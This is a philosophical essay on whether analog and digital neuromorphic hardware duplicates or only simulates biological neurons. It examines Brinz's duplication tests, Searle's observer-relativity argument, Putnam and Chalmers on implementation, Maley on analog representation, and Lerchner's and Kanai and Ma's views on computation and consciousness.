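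On the analog view, a silicon neuron could belong in the same category as the brain without any chemistry. Chalmers's digital chip poses a difficulty for this view. If the chip calculated the membrane voltage to within a microvolt, in short enough steps, its error would be smaller than the thermal noise on a 200 pF membrane, which is about 4.5 µV. The error's effect on neighbouring neurons would be undetectable among the neuron's own random variations. A defender of the analog view would have to say that continuous change matters even when it makes no detectable difference to what the neuron does. They could hold that position coherently, but they would give up the usual reason for caring about a computation, which is what it enables a system to do.

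The view also applies to materials other than silicon. The water level in a draining tank falls continuously, so a large enough network of tanks and siphons would be an analog computer too. Anyone who rejects Searle's water pipes as absurd therefore needs another reason to accept the chip.

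## Tests for whether a circuit duplicates a neuron

A network of draining tanks, a silicon neuron and a program on a laptop can all follow the equation for a leaky membrane. A philosopher therefore needs a test based on something besides the equation to say that one of them duplicates the membrane and another doesn't.

In *Analog Simulation* (1994), Russell Trenholme based a test on causes. In what he calls an analog simulation, causes and effects in the simulating process match those in the simulated process almost one for one. In a symbolic simulation, a theory links the two processes. The hardware's states correspond to steps in the theory, which also describes the target, but the causes at work in the hardware need not resemble those in the target.

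In the circuit made of a capacitor and a resistor, charge sets the voltage, the voltage drives a current, and the current removes charge. The same loop occurs in the membrane. On the laptop, the number for the voltage changes because the processor fetches it, multiplies it by 0.99 and writes back the result, and none of these steps corresponds to charge leaking away. The 1991 silicon neuron fits the description of an analog simulation especially well. Douglas and Mahowald explain in their patent that the silicon neuron's modules correspond one to one with a biological neuron's physical components, so a designer doesn't need to know how the whole cell turns inputs into outputs. The tanks also fit, since the water's depth sets the pressure, the pressure drives the flow, and the flow lowers the depth.

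A test for causal dependence between successive states can't separate the laptop from the circuit, because both pass it. Suppose someone changes the laptop's stored distance from rest from 10 mV to 5 mV in the middle of a run. The next step gives 4.95 mV, which is what the model predicts for a membrane moved to the same voltage. Each stored number therefore depends causally on the one before it, much as one voltage depends on another. *Heads or Tails* (2025) requires this kind of causal consistency in any simulation.

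An analog silicon neuron and a numerical simulation differ only when described in terms of their physical parts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, calls the causal structure of digital hardware fundamentally different from that of the algorithm it runs. It also asks whether a coarser description of the same machine might show a single, causally connected whole, so Trenholme's test needs a reason to prefer the finer description.

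### Brinz's definitions

The philosopher Johannes Brinz proposes a stricter test in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, starting from Searle's demand for a machine with the brain's causal powers. Duplicating all of a Chinese speaker's causal powers would mean copying every memory and emotion, which is far more than understanding Chinese requires. Brinz also does not require a duplicate to belong to the same natural kind as its target, and counts a total artificial heart as a duplicate although it is not a heart in the biological sense. A duplicate must instead have the causal powers relevant to a given phenomenon, and Brinz uses scientific models to identify them.

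A model, on this account, has three parts: a mathematical structure, a statement of which measurable property each variable and parameter stands for, and a statement of which causal process makes the variables change. A system S simulates a target T, relative to a model M of T, if and only if S's measurable properties map onto M's mathematical states. A system D duplicates T relative to M if and only if it meets three conditions:

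1. D's measurable properties are isomorphic to M's mathematical states, meaning that they match one to one, with none left over, and keep the same structure.
2. They are the properties that M names.
3. The causal processes that M names govern D.

Brinz illustrates the definitions with a model of a forest fire. The model divides the forest into a grid of cells and gives each cell a number: 0 for empty ground, 1 for an unburned tree and 2 for a burning one. At each step, a tree next to a burning tree catches fire, a burning tree becomes empty ground, and everything else stays the same. A row that reads 1 1 2 0 1 becomes 1 2 0 0 1 and then 2 0 0 0 1. The last tree survives because the fire can't cross the gap.

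A laptop can store each cell as two bits, so that 01 stands for a tree and 10 for a burning tree. The bits change according to the model, but no part of the memory burns, so the laptop only simulates the fire. Next, students put candles on a chessboard, light the neighbours of each burning candle and take away the burned ones. The candles have the named properties, since they are unburned, burning or burned, but the fire spreads because the students follow instructions, so this is still a simulation. Finally, the students replace the candles with matches, placed so closely that one burning match lights the next. Heat now spreads the fire, so the matches duplicate the fire relative to the model.

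If a model describes the wrong process, even the system it was built to describe fails the third condition. As Brinz notes, Kepler's model and Einstein's physics give nearly the same planetary positions but explain them by different causes. If Einstein was right, no planet moves by the process in Kepler's model, so the planets themselves fail the condition. Hodgkin and Huxley thought their picture of gating particles was unlikely to be correct in detail. If they were right, a strict reading of the test would imply that a living squid neuron doesn't duplicate itself relative to their model. Brinz therefore needs either a true model or some tolerance for errors about causes.

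### Six criteria for a duplicate brain

To get from forest fires to brains, Brinz uses a model that Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published in 2008. It covers the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, and has a million spiking neurons and half a billion synapses. Two equations describe each neuron:

C dv/dt = k(v − vr)(v − vt) − u + I

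du/dt = a(b(v − vr) − u)

Here v is the membrane potential, C the capacitance and I the input current. The variable u sums up the effects of voltage-gated currents, vr and vt are the resting and threshold voltages, and k, a and b are constants. Each synapse has four more equations, for its strength, its conductance, the local dopamine concentration and the activity of an enzyme involved in learning. That makes more than two billion equations, which Izhikevich and Edelman ran on a cluster of 60 processors. The cluster simulated the model's target. To duplicate it, Brinz says, a system would have to meet at least these criteria:

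1. It contains vast numbers of parts with a neuron's capacitance, potential and current, and vast numbers with the measurable properties of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts produce spikes.
3. Its dynamics depend on ion transport.
4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like parts.
5. Those parts change their strength over both short and long periods.
6. The neuron-like and synapse-like parts have appropriate connections.

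The criteria come from one example, and Brinz expects there to be more. Most of them follow from the variables in the equations, but ion transport doesn't. Izhikevich and Edelman described their model as phenomenological, meaning it deliberately avoids proposing specific causal processes. Brinz takes the processes from Hodgkin and Huxley's work because Izhikevich had earlier presented the neuron equations as an efficient version of theirs. This reading is reasonable, but it means that ion transport, the criterion that counts most against silicon, comes from Brinz's interpretation.

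Brinz thinks that existing devices meet each criterion separately, except perhaps the last, but that no machine comes close to meeting them all. For example, the artificial synapse that responded to dopamine from rat cells counts towards the fourth criterion, and the 1991 silicon neuron counts towards the second.

### Duplicating a computation

Someone who thinks the mind is a computation can reply that a circuit doesn't need to duplicate the brain's biology. Brinz therefore adds a relaxed test for models of computation, which he takes to be medium independent. In such a model, any measurable property can stand for a variable if it rises and falls in proportion to that variable, and any physical process will do if it has the right structure.

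An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. A gate that uses voltages and one that uses magnetisation duplicate each other's computation. Structure still matters, though. A one-tape Turing machine doesn't duplicate a two-tape machine, even if it can imitate every step. For a neural network, the test requires artificial neurons that interact locally with artificial synapses, connected as in the model. Brinz's clearest example is a wooden teaching device in which the levers' movements stand for the neurons' activity and the positions of strings and pulleys stand for the strengths of the connections.

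Most artificial neural networks calculate a neuron's activity by multiplying each input by a weight, adding the results and applying a fixed function to the total. Brinz considers chips with memristors good candidates for duplicating small networks of this kind. A memristor is a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. A circuit of memristors can multiply and add without any stored numbers. Suppose inputs of 0.1 V and 0.2 V reach an artificial neuron through memristors of 10 and 20 kilohms. Each memristor lets through 10 microamperes, and the currents add up to 20 microamperes where the wires join. If the first memristor's resistance drops to 5 kilohms, its current doubles and the total rises to 30 microamperes.

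Brinz writes that the resistance changes in proportion to the weight, but in this circuit the weight doubled when the resistance halved. The weight therefore matches the conductance, which is one divided by the resistance. The claim still holds with this correction. Negative weights are harder to match because a conductance can't be negative. Designers commonly represent a negative weight by the difference between two memristors' conductances. Many pairs of conductances give the same difference, so the match is one to one only if the difference itself counts as the measurable property.

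According to Brinz, a laptop running the same network fails the relaxed test because the voltages in its memory don't rise and fall with the variables. *Universe creation on a computer* makes a similar argument about simulated universes. A digital computer doesn't use the intricate physical structure of its memory to represent anything, whereas an analog computer's states might share a structure with what they represent.

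This objection applies only to models with continuous variables. In a network of neurons that are simply on or off, one high or low voltage can match each neuron's state exactly. A chip with a separate logic circuit for each neuron, wired together as the model specifies, would still pass the test even though it would be entirely digital.

### Four systems and two models

The table applies both tests. The biophysical model is Hodgkin and Huxley's. Its variables are read as a membrane voltage and the states of ion channels, and its process as ions flowing through those channels. The abstract model is AdEx, treated as a model of computation.

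| System | Biophysical: named properties | Biophysical: named processes | Abstract: proportional quantities | Abstract: required structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop simulation | No, bits encode them | No | No | No, a few processors update the neurons in turn |
| SpiNNaker2 | No, bits encode them | No | No | Partly, many cores work at once but each handles many neurons |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Partly, a membrane voltage but no separate channel states | No, electrons move through transistors | Yes, one capacitor for V and another for w | Mostly, though spikes share lines |
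| 1991 silicon neuron | Partly, a membrane voltage, with currents standing for channel states | No, electrons move through transistors | Partly, it leaks, fires and adapts, but by different equations | Yes, for a single neuron |

None of the four systems duplicates a neuron as the biophysical model describes it. BrainScaleS-2 comes close to duplicating one as the more abstract AdEx model describes it. The 1991 silicon neuron has more parts that correspond to a cell's, but it matches AdEx less closely than BrainScaleS-2 does because its designers were imitating ion channels, not the AdEx equations.

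Whether a circuit duplicates a neuron can depend on how the neuron's process is described, even when the equations stay the same. Suppose the biophysical model's process is described as electric charge flowing onto and off a capacitor, without specifying what carries the charge. Ions and electrons both fit that description, so both analog circuits come much closer to duplicating the neuron. A more detailed description counts against them again. In a real leak, current flows through the membrane between the inside of the cell and the outside. In the 1991 neuron, an amplifier imitates the leak, and its current flows into the power supply. Douglas and Mahowald point out that it doesn't flow into the terminal that represents the resting potential.

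Brinz applies the criteria inconsistently when he counts SpiNNaker2 towards the first one, as a system with up to 10 million hardware "neurons". The paper he cites for this, *SpiNNaker 2* (Mayr, Höppner and Furber, 2019), describes 10 million processor cores. Each core calculates its neurons for a time step, typically 1 ms, and then exchanges spikes with the others. Programs on the finished chip use the same method, updating the neurons' states at regular intervals (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *SpiNNaker2*).

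One core can also simulate many neurons. *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) estimates that the first SpiNNaker machine, with about a million cores, could run roughly a billion neurons, or a thousand per core. The 10 million cores were the planned total. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) gives the full design as 70,000 chips, while Gonzalez and colleagues report that manufacturers had made just over 35,000, with about 5 million cores in total.

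More importantly, a SpiNNaker2 core has no capacitance, potential or current that stands for a neuron's. This is why Brinz denies that digital simulations duplicate neural computations, so SpiNNaker2 can't satisfy the first criterion. Perhaps he meant only that engineers can now build machines with that many parts. Neurogrid would have been a better example, since it has about as many silicon neurons as the 2008 model has neurons, and they have real membrane voltages. Their feedback current also grows with the square of the voltage, as in that model, though Neurogrid's shared synapses still fall short.

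The mistake is easy to make because "neuromorphic" covers both kinds of machine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* also says that spiking neuromorphic chips have no central clock and that each neuron has its own continuous timeline. This is true of the analog membranes on BrainScaleS-2, but not of the neurons on SpiNNaker2.

### Stretched voltages and shortened times

The 1991 neuron's voltage range is ten times as wide as a cell's, and BrainScaleS-2 runs a thousand times faster than biological neurons. Brinz doesn't say whether a duplicate may differ from its target in scale or speed, but his forest-fire example suggests that it may. He counts the matches as a duplicate even though a match is much smaller than a tree and burns out much sooner. The forest-fire model measures space in cells and time in steps, not in metres and seconds.

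Rescaling voltages is more complicated because the 1991 neuron also shifts them. Its voltage equals 2.5 V plus ten times the cell's membrane potential, so a resting potential of −70 mV becomes 1.8 V. A 7 mV rise from rest changes the size of the cell's voltage by 10%, but the matching 70 mV rise changes the circuit's by only about 4%. The circuit therefore fails Brinz's demand for equal proportions if we measure each voltage from zero. It is more sensible to measure from rest, because only differences in voltage drive currents. The circuit then meets the demand, since doubling the cell's distance from rest also doubles the circuit's.

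Other changes of scale are harder to judge. In Hynna and Boahen's ion-channel circuit, the capacitor's voltage fails the test because it follows the logarithm of the open fraction u and so isn't proportional to u. But if a modeller rewrites the channel equation with log u as its variable, the voltage is proportional to that variable. The physics and the predictions are the same in both versions, so the verdict seems to depend only on notation, and Brinz needs a rule for choosing between equivalent equations.

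Whether a circuit must run at a neuron's speed depends on what it has to interact with. A sealed network has nothing outside it to keep up with, but an artificial heart that beat a thousand times too fast would be useless in a patient, because the blood would still flow at its own pace. Douglas and Mahowald say in their patent that their neuron could in principle run about a million times faster than a living one, but that they preferred the natural speed so that it could deal with the real world. The test also depends on what the model specifies. A chip with a membrane time constant of 10 µs doesn't match a model that fixes it at 10 ms, but it can match one that specifies only the ratios between time constants.

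### Objections to the test

Some critics doubt that duplication depends on a model, since people can copy things without modelling them. Brinz replies that nobody has to write the model down. If a lazy student plays with matches on the chessboard, the fire spreads as it would for a student studying forest fires, and the same model describes both. He also compares an artificial heart made of metal and ceramics, which pumps blood, with one printed from human cells, which has the right tissue but can't do a heart's work. Each duplicates the heart relative to a different model, which explains why people are willing to call both hearts.

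The comparison works well in engineering, where a surgeon who needs a pump knows which model to use. But Brinz accepts that things are only ever relevant to someone, for some purpose, and it would be strange if a chip's ability to feel pain depended on a modeller's purposes. A defender of the test can reply that purposes only decide which question is being asked, and that the chip either has the causes of pain or doesn't. The modeller would then have to identify those causes correctly, rather than being free to choose them.

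Another objection is that no physical system matches a mathematical model exactly. Brinz borrows a standard answer from the philosophy of science, that a model comes with stated or implied margins of error. He also argues that if the target and the duplicate are each isomorphic to the model, they are isomorphic to each other. This follows only if the matches are exact. If the model's time constant is 10 ms, a cell at 10.5 ms and a circuit at 9.5 ms are both within 5% of it, but they differ from each other by about 10%.

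Researchers have not agreed on how closely a silicon neuron must match a biological one to count as a duplicate. Requiring the same number of spikes would be too strict, because even a single BrainScaleS-2 neuron can give different counts from run to run. A margin wide enough to allow this variation would also allow many other differences.

Defenders of digital duplicates have a more direct objection. Temperature is real and measurable, though no single molecule has one. A pattern of bits may likewise have a higher-level property, the number it represents, such as 0.93, which rises and falls as the model requires. Brinz answers that temperatures have a natural order from cold to hot, whereas only a chosen code puts patterns of bits in order. This difference is serious if number codes are only conventions. The case is less clear when the code has a physical effect in the machine. On BrainScaleS-2,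 six stored bits set the height of a current pulse, and pulse heights have a natural order from small to large.

Brinz also replies that, even if representing a number were a measurable property, the memory cells for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than the cells for two unconnected ones. That is true of the wiring. But if neuron A's stored voltage is changed, the program may later change the stored voltage of a neuron connected to A, while leaving an unconnected neuron's alone. The influence is selective, although it passes through a shared processor. Spikes on BrainScaleS-2 also share lines, so if sharing a route disqualifies the laptop, it also counts against most large analog networks, and only small circuits with a separate wire for each connection would pass.

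In a 2017 essay on virtual reality, Chalmers argued that virtual objects really exist and virtual events really take place. On this view, a simulated neuron has a virtual membrane potential, which a researcher can read from the program as they would read a voltage from a voltmeter. If the simulation is accurate, that potential follows the model, so the computer would contain a virtual duplicate of the cell.

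Brinz points out that even Chalmers doesn't consider virtual properties identical to the physical ones they mirror. A virtual voltage therefore can't satisfy a biophysical model that includes a voltage. It might still satisfy the relaxed test, which accepts any suitable property. Against this, Brinz cites doubts about whether virtual events cause anything, and the philosopher Claus Beisbart's argument that a computer's calculations don't determine which virtual objects it contains. The forest fire program, for example, could equally well simulate a spreading disease, with patients in place of trees.

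Beisbart's argument is a problem for anyone who thinks that the computer contains virtual trees. It is less of a problem for a virtual duplicate of a computation because, under the relaxed test, it doesn't matter whether the changing property belongs to trees or to patients, as long as it changes in the right way. Brinz's case against such duplicates therefore rests mainly on causation. The duplicate has the structure it needs if the virtual potential of one neuron really makes another neuron's potential rise, but not if the processor and its memory cause all the changes and the virtual potential is only a description of the result.

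### Back to Searle's question

Brinz also argues that the test does not make one country a duplicate of another. Two forest fires, one in Germany and one in Portugal, can duplicate each other relative to the fire model, which leaves out railways and architecture. The countries themselves do not duplicate each other relative to that model, even though every other difference between them is also irrelevant to it. Brinz's reason is that a model represents something only if people can use it to draw conclusions about that thing, and the fire model supports conclusions only about fires.

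The same answer limits what can be concluded if BrainScaleS-2 passes the test for AdEx. AdEx supports conclusions about when a neuron fires but not, by itself, about whether a brain understands Chinese. A chip that duplicates a neuron's firing therefore has not been shown to duplicate the neuron's contribution to understanding. That would require showing that understanding depends only on the features AdEx includes, a point on which Searle and his critics disagreed.

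Under Brinz's test, Searle's question therefore becomes which model to choose. Physiologists can test models of firing against recordings and drop those that fit badly. A model of consciousness would also need variables that stand for measurable properties, but nobody knows how to measure consciousness except through behaviour and reports, which a simulation might reproduce. Researchers can measure brain activity that accompanies consciousness, but they would still have to decide which parts of that activity produce it.

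Brinz suggests that duplicating neural computations may be enough for many mental abilities, and leaves the question of which criteria a duplicate brain must meet to further research. The relaxed test can establish that BrainScaleS-2 has continuous quantities that follow the model and that a laptop has no such quantities. Someone who thinks that a mind depends only on the function a brain carries out can accept that result and still say that the laptop has everything a mind needs.

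## Whether an analog circuit's activity depends on how we interpret it

Brinz's relaxed test assumes that a machine either carries out a certain computation or doesn't. Searle came to reject that assumption. In a 1990 lecture, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, and in a book two years later, he argued that physics alone doesn't make anything a computer, because someone has to treat its physical states as symbols. If so, whether a chip computes a neuron depends partly on the chip's users. Computation would then be a poor basis for a mind, since whether a person is in pain doesn't depend on how other people describe their brain.

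### The wall that runs WordStar

Searle started from Alan Turing's definition, on which a computer rewrites 0s and 1s according to rules. Physically, a laptop's circuits have voltages, and engineers have agreed to count some as 0 and others as 1. Cognitive scientists had pointed out that cogs, water pipes or trained pigeons could do the same job, and they welcomed this because it meant that a mind might run on many kinds of hardware. Searle thought it should worry them. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a certain physical effect. The definition of a computer requires no particular physical effect, only a pattern of 0s and 1s that someone assigns.

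He argued that, on that definition, everything is a computer under some description. The wall behind him would count as running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would count as running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle conceded that a stricter definition could probably exclude walls, for instance by requiring the program's states to cause one another. But he didn't think this would make computing a physical fact about brains, because a physical state would still count as computational only after someone had given it a computational role. Preston, discussing the 1992 book, notes that Searle considered this argument more fundamental than the one about the wall. It also goes further than the Chinese room argument, in which Searle accepted that a computer manipulates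 symbols but denied that this gives it understanding. In the later argument, he denied that a computer contains any symbols at all unless someone interprets it.

### Putnam's recipe and Chalmers's reply

Searle did not explain how to find WordStar in a wall, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had in 1988 published a method for doing something similar. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through it step by step. The method concerns finite automata, machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between states A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA.

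Radiation from the surroundings keeps changing a rock slightly, so the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice between 12:00 and 12:07. We can call the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. If we define a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through abababa, as the automaton requires. The same procedure works for any other automaton that takes no input.

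Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only a trace, the sequence of states in one run. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from a to b however it came to be in a. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state on neither list. Most automata also have transitions that a given run never uses, such as one from C to D. A machine that implements such an automaton would go to D if it were ever in C, but Putnam's method doesn't specify which states of the rock count as C.

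Chalmers then found a way to repair the recipe, which a discharging capacitor illustrates. With a time constant of 10 ms, its voltage falls from 10 mV to 9.05 mV in the first millisecond, then to 8.19, 7.41, 6.70, 6.07, 5.49 and 4.97 mV. If we label the range from 10 to 9.05 mV A, the next range B, the next A again, and so on, the capacitor reliably runs through ABABABA in seven milliseconds. If someone sets its voltage anywhere in one of the first three A ranges, the voltage falls into a B range next.

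Chalmers calls a part that reliably goes through such a sequence a clock. He adds a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone sets it. The voltage ranges stand for A and B when the dial is at 1, and the same ranges can stand for C, D and any later states when it is at 2. Chalmers proved that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input, and most ordinary objects probably contain both.

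Blocking the repaired recipe requires a richer kind of automaton, such as a neural network, whose state is a list with a value for each neuron. Each neuron's next value depends on the values of particular others. Shiller (2026) explains in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* that Chalmers's simplest proposal requires a separate physical region for each value. The capacitor with a dial fails this requirement because an interpreter would have to read every neuron's value from the same two parts. A wall has plenty of regions, but they don't affect one another in the right way. If neuron 2 fires only after neuron 1 has fired, then preventing the spike in region 1 must also prevent the spike in region 2, as it does on BrainScaleS-2 but not in a wall.

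Chalmers developed this account for digital systems and says in *On implementing a computation* (1994) that it covers "all other discrete computational formalisms", which leaves out equations with continuous variables. The natural extension to analog circuits is to ask what a circuit would have done from other starting values. If someone charges the capacitor to 5 mV instead of 10, it should reach 1.84 mV after 10 ms. Engineers make such checks whenever they calibrate a silicon neuron.

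The computer scientist Mark Bishop doubts that it matters what a system would have done with other inputs. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Suppose one synapse on a chip receives no spikes during a run. Cutting it would change how the network responds to other inputs, but all the voltages in this run could stay the same. If experience depends only on what actually happens, cutting the idle synapse can't affect it, so a matching trace should be enough.

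Chalmers's side can answer that a system's causal organisation is an actual property even when part of it is idle, just as a bridge is strong when nobody is crossing it. That is a good answer about implementation, but it is less clear why a synapse that does nothing should affect what someone feels.

### What a rising voltage has that bits lack

Few people would say that a warm stone cooling in still air is computing the voltage of a leaky membrane, but the stone is harder to rule out as a computer than Putnam's rock. It loses heat at a rate roughly proportional to how much warmer it is than the air, so its temperature follows the same equation as the membrane's voltage. This match holds for any starting temperature and does not require the strange lists of states that Putnam's rock does.

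*Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) defines analog computation as a mechanism's manipulation of analog representations. Under this definition, the stone is excluded because its temperature doesn't represent anything. A representation is analog if the amount of some physical property consistently rises, or consistently falls, as the represented quantity rises. The property doesn't have to vary continuously. A clock's second hand is analog even if it ticks, because a larger angle represents more time, and some twentieth-century analog computers had parts whose voltage jumped between fixed levels. Each representation also has a resolution, so a slight wobble of the second hand after a tick doesn't represent anything.

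Maley says that digital computers instead represent a number by its name, a string of digits. Suppose a variable in a neuron model rises from 0.6 to 0.9. In an analog circuit, a capacitor's voltage can rise from 0.6 V to 0.9 V. In a common 16-bit digital format, the first six bits for both values mean "positive, and multiply by one half". The last ten bits form a whole number n, and the value represented is half of 1 + n/1024.

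| Value | Capacitor | Sixteen bits | n | Value if 0 and 1 swap meanings in the last ten bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 V | 0 01110 0011001101 | 205 | 0.8994 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 V | 0 01110 1100110011 | 819 | 0.5996 |

When the value rises from 0.6 to 0.9, five bits change from 0 to 1, four change from 1 to 0, and seven stay the same. The number of 1s doesn't consistently rise with the value either. It is eight for 0.6, nine for 0.9, and four for 1.0.

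The last column shows what the same patterns mean if programmers adopt a different code. The pattern for 0.6 now means almost exactly 0.9, and vice versa, though no voltage in the memory has changed. The processor doesn't prevent this, because people can reinterpret its circuits too. For example, a logic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high means 1, but an OR gate if high means 0.

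Whatever the code, 0.9 V is a higher voltage than 0.6 V. However, an engineer could let each voltage represent 1.5 minus its size in volts, so that 0.9 V represented 0.6 and 0.6 V represented 0.9. Maley's definition allows this because the represented value consistently falls as the voltage rises. A new code can therefore reverse the order of the represented values on an analog circuit too, but it cannot rearrange them arbitrarily. On any rising or falling scale, 0.75 V represents something between the values for 0.6 V and 0.9 V, while a new digital code could give the pattern for 0.75 any meaning.

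An interpreter could also break Maley's rule and give the voltages random meanings. The capacitor's advantage is that its states have a physical order for the rule to follow. A string of digits has no such order, although each memory cell does, and Maley accepts that each cell on its own is an analog representation of its digit.

### Following equations, computing and representing

Three claims about a silicon neuron are easy to confuse: that its voltages follow certain equations, that it computes, and that it represents a neuron.

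The behaviour of the voltages doesn't depend on interpretation. If everyone leaves the laboratory, a capacitor at 0.9 V still drives more current through a resistor than one at 0.6 V, and a silicon neuron that crosses its threshold still sends a spike. Searle could accept this, since he contrasted computation with physical features such as mass. But people have to choose how to describe the circuit. A capacitor has a temperature and a weight as well as a voltage, and someone decided to compare the voltage with a membrane's. The value assigned to the voltage also depends on the reference point. Measured from 0.8 V instead of zero, 0.6 V and 0.9 V become −0.2 V and 0.1 V, but the difference is still 0.3 V.

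Whether a circuit counts as following an equation can depend on the chosen tolerance. A capacitor that is at 3.49 mV when it should be at 3.68 mV follows the leaky equation to within 0.2 mV but not to within 0.1 mV. Once someone has chosen the quantity, scale and tolerance, though, measuring the voltage shows whether the circuit follows the equation, regardless of which result they prefer. The same is true of the voltages in a laptop's memory, so this is not special to analog circuits.

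Whether the circuit computes depends on what computing requires. If computing only requires a causal structure that mirrors a formal one, the circuit computes whether or not anyone knows it, and so does the cooling stone. If computing requires representation, the stone doesn't compute, and neither do most circuits with resistors, though Maley says people could interpret them as multiplying voltages. But Maley's definition applies to things people already take to be representations, so it doesn't explain what makes a voltage represent something. If the explanation is that people use it that way, then Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer is true of analog computers too.

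Oron Shagrir, another philosopher of computation, calls his view "analog-model". Maley says that on Shagrir's view, this kind of computing involves simulating or modelling a system, and that the view has much in common with Maley's own. BrainScaleS-2 models a system when researchers use it to study neurons. A living membrane isn't a model of a membrane, but it could still compute if its voltage modelled something else, such as the brightness of a light. On this view, a chip and the cell it imitates might both be computing, but they would be computing different things.

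Perhaps a voltage can represent something through its role in a larger device, without anyone interpreting it. The silicon neurons that kept Stradmann and Schemmel's motor turning might be an example. Their voltages depended on the motor's angle and affected its current, so one could say they represented the angle for the controller itself. Searle could reply that this makes the neurons part of a controller, which has physical effects like a carburettor, and that calling it a computer adds nothing.

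Whether a circuit represents a neuron depends much more clearly on people. The silicon neurons in the navigation experiment represented a bee's neurons, but those that drove the motor didn't represent any animal's. Both were the same kind of circuit, and the difference was what the researchers wanted from them. Maley gives an older example, a circuit whose output voltage represents the position of a mass on a spring. The same voltage could represent anything else that follows the same equation. An operator can also scale values down, using 7 V to represent 700, for example.

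A mind in a chip is therefore unlikely to depend on whether the chip represents a neuron. It might depend on the voltages themselves, or on computation if computing needs no interpreter. Some people doubt that brains compute. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, part of an exchange about the book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), accepts computational models of neural systems as legitimate science but questions whether the systems literally compute. If they don't, Searle's argument undermines only the theory that minds are computations and doesn't apply to brains or physical emulations.

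### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner builds on the idea that computation needs an interpreter. Lerchner argues that the interpreter must already have experiences, so computation cannot produce consciousness. The paper was downloaded 28,304 times in six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). Lerchner states that the paper's findings do not reflect DeepMind's views.

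Lerchner's argument begins with a "mapmaker", an agent that forms concepts such as "red" from experience and then assigns physical states to them as symbols. Physics can supply stable states, such as a transistor that settles at 5 V, but it doesn't sort them into a finite alphabet of symbols. A change from 2.0 V to 2.1 V is physically real, but it doesn't affect the computation if the designers treat both voltages as the same symbol. The same sequence of voltages could represent a melody, that melody backwards or a stream of share prices. Lerchner concludes that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation. On this view, computation can't explain consciousness because it already requires a conscious agent.

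Lerchner extends this to "all forms of computation, whether digital, analog, or quantum". On this view, an analog clock is only moving metal until someone takes a certain position of its hands to mean three o'clock. The same applies to fully analog neuromorphic chips, because as soon as someone identifies a pattern of charge as the chip's output or hidden state, they have turned it into a symbol.

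Lerchner's claim that processing information requires a finite alphabet fits analog machines badly. A clock's hand can represent time by its angle without anyone dividing the dial into symbols, and information theory covers continuous signals too. But the claim that an interpreter is required doesn't depend on a finite alphabet. Maley would agree that the hand's angle has to represent something for the clock to count as computing.

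The argument also mostly doesn't apply to physical emulation. A silicon neuron's voltage drives the next circuit whether or not anyone calls it a hidden state. Lerchner allows that a non-biological system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, and an emulation reproduces some of a neuron's physical dynamics. Lerchner rejects silicon neurons that copy only electrical firing because they lack the metabolism of living cells, but an argument about interpretation can't establish whether consciousness needs metabolism.

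The argument against programs depends heavily on the claim that concepts require experience. Lerchner considers an algorithm that sorts data into clusters without human guidance, and argues that a cluster of red things is not a concept of red, because the algorithm doesn't experience red. Someone who thinks computation can produce experience would not accept that premise.

Describing a process is also different from carrying it out. Only people who have concepts can describe a stomach as digesting, but stomachs digested food long before anyone described them. Lerchner would say that digestion is a physical process and computation only a description. But a logic gate responds to 2.0 V and 2.1 V in the same way whether or not anyone observes it. Its designers chose the boundary between high and low voltages, and that boundary is now a physical property of the gate. Lerchner accepts that machines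 have such stable states, but says they are not yet symbols. The dispute is then about whether a mind needs symbols with assigned meanings or only the causal pattern.

Lerchner adds that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything feels pain. That is true, but a sodium channel also opens because of the voltage across the membrane. Lerchner holds that in a living organism, experience is part of the physical process. This may be right, but the gate example doesn't show why the same couldn't be true of a chip.

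### Groupings that belong to the machine

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to define when a way of grouping physical states belongs to the system itself. Physical causes must carry the system from one group to the next, and interventions must change these transitions lawfully. The structure must stay the same when the labels change, and the groups must differ in what they do, not in what someone takes them to mean. The current group and the input must together determine the next group.

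A simple neuron shows how this can rule out a grouping. Suppose the threshold is 10 mV above rest, and someone sorts the neuron's voltages into "below threshold" and "at or above threshold". An input that adds 6 mV makes the neuron fire if it starts 5 mV above rest, but not if it starts 2 mV above. Both starting points are below threshold, so the grouping fails because the group and the input don't determine whether the neuron fires. Tracking the voltage itself works, as long as there is no noise. On this approach, the pattern of transitions that the melodies and share prices have in common belongs to the machine, and the melodies and share prices are only labels.

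So far, Kanai and Ma have worked this out only for systems with a finite number of states, separate time steps and no randomness. A silicon neuron has a continuous voltage and electrical noise, so their framework currently suits a digital computer better. Several groupings, some finer than others, might also count as the same machine, and Kanai and Ma leave open how to choose the one that matters for consciousness.

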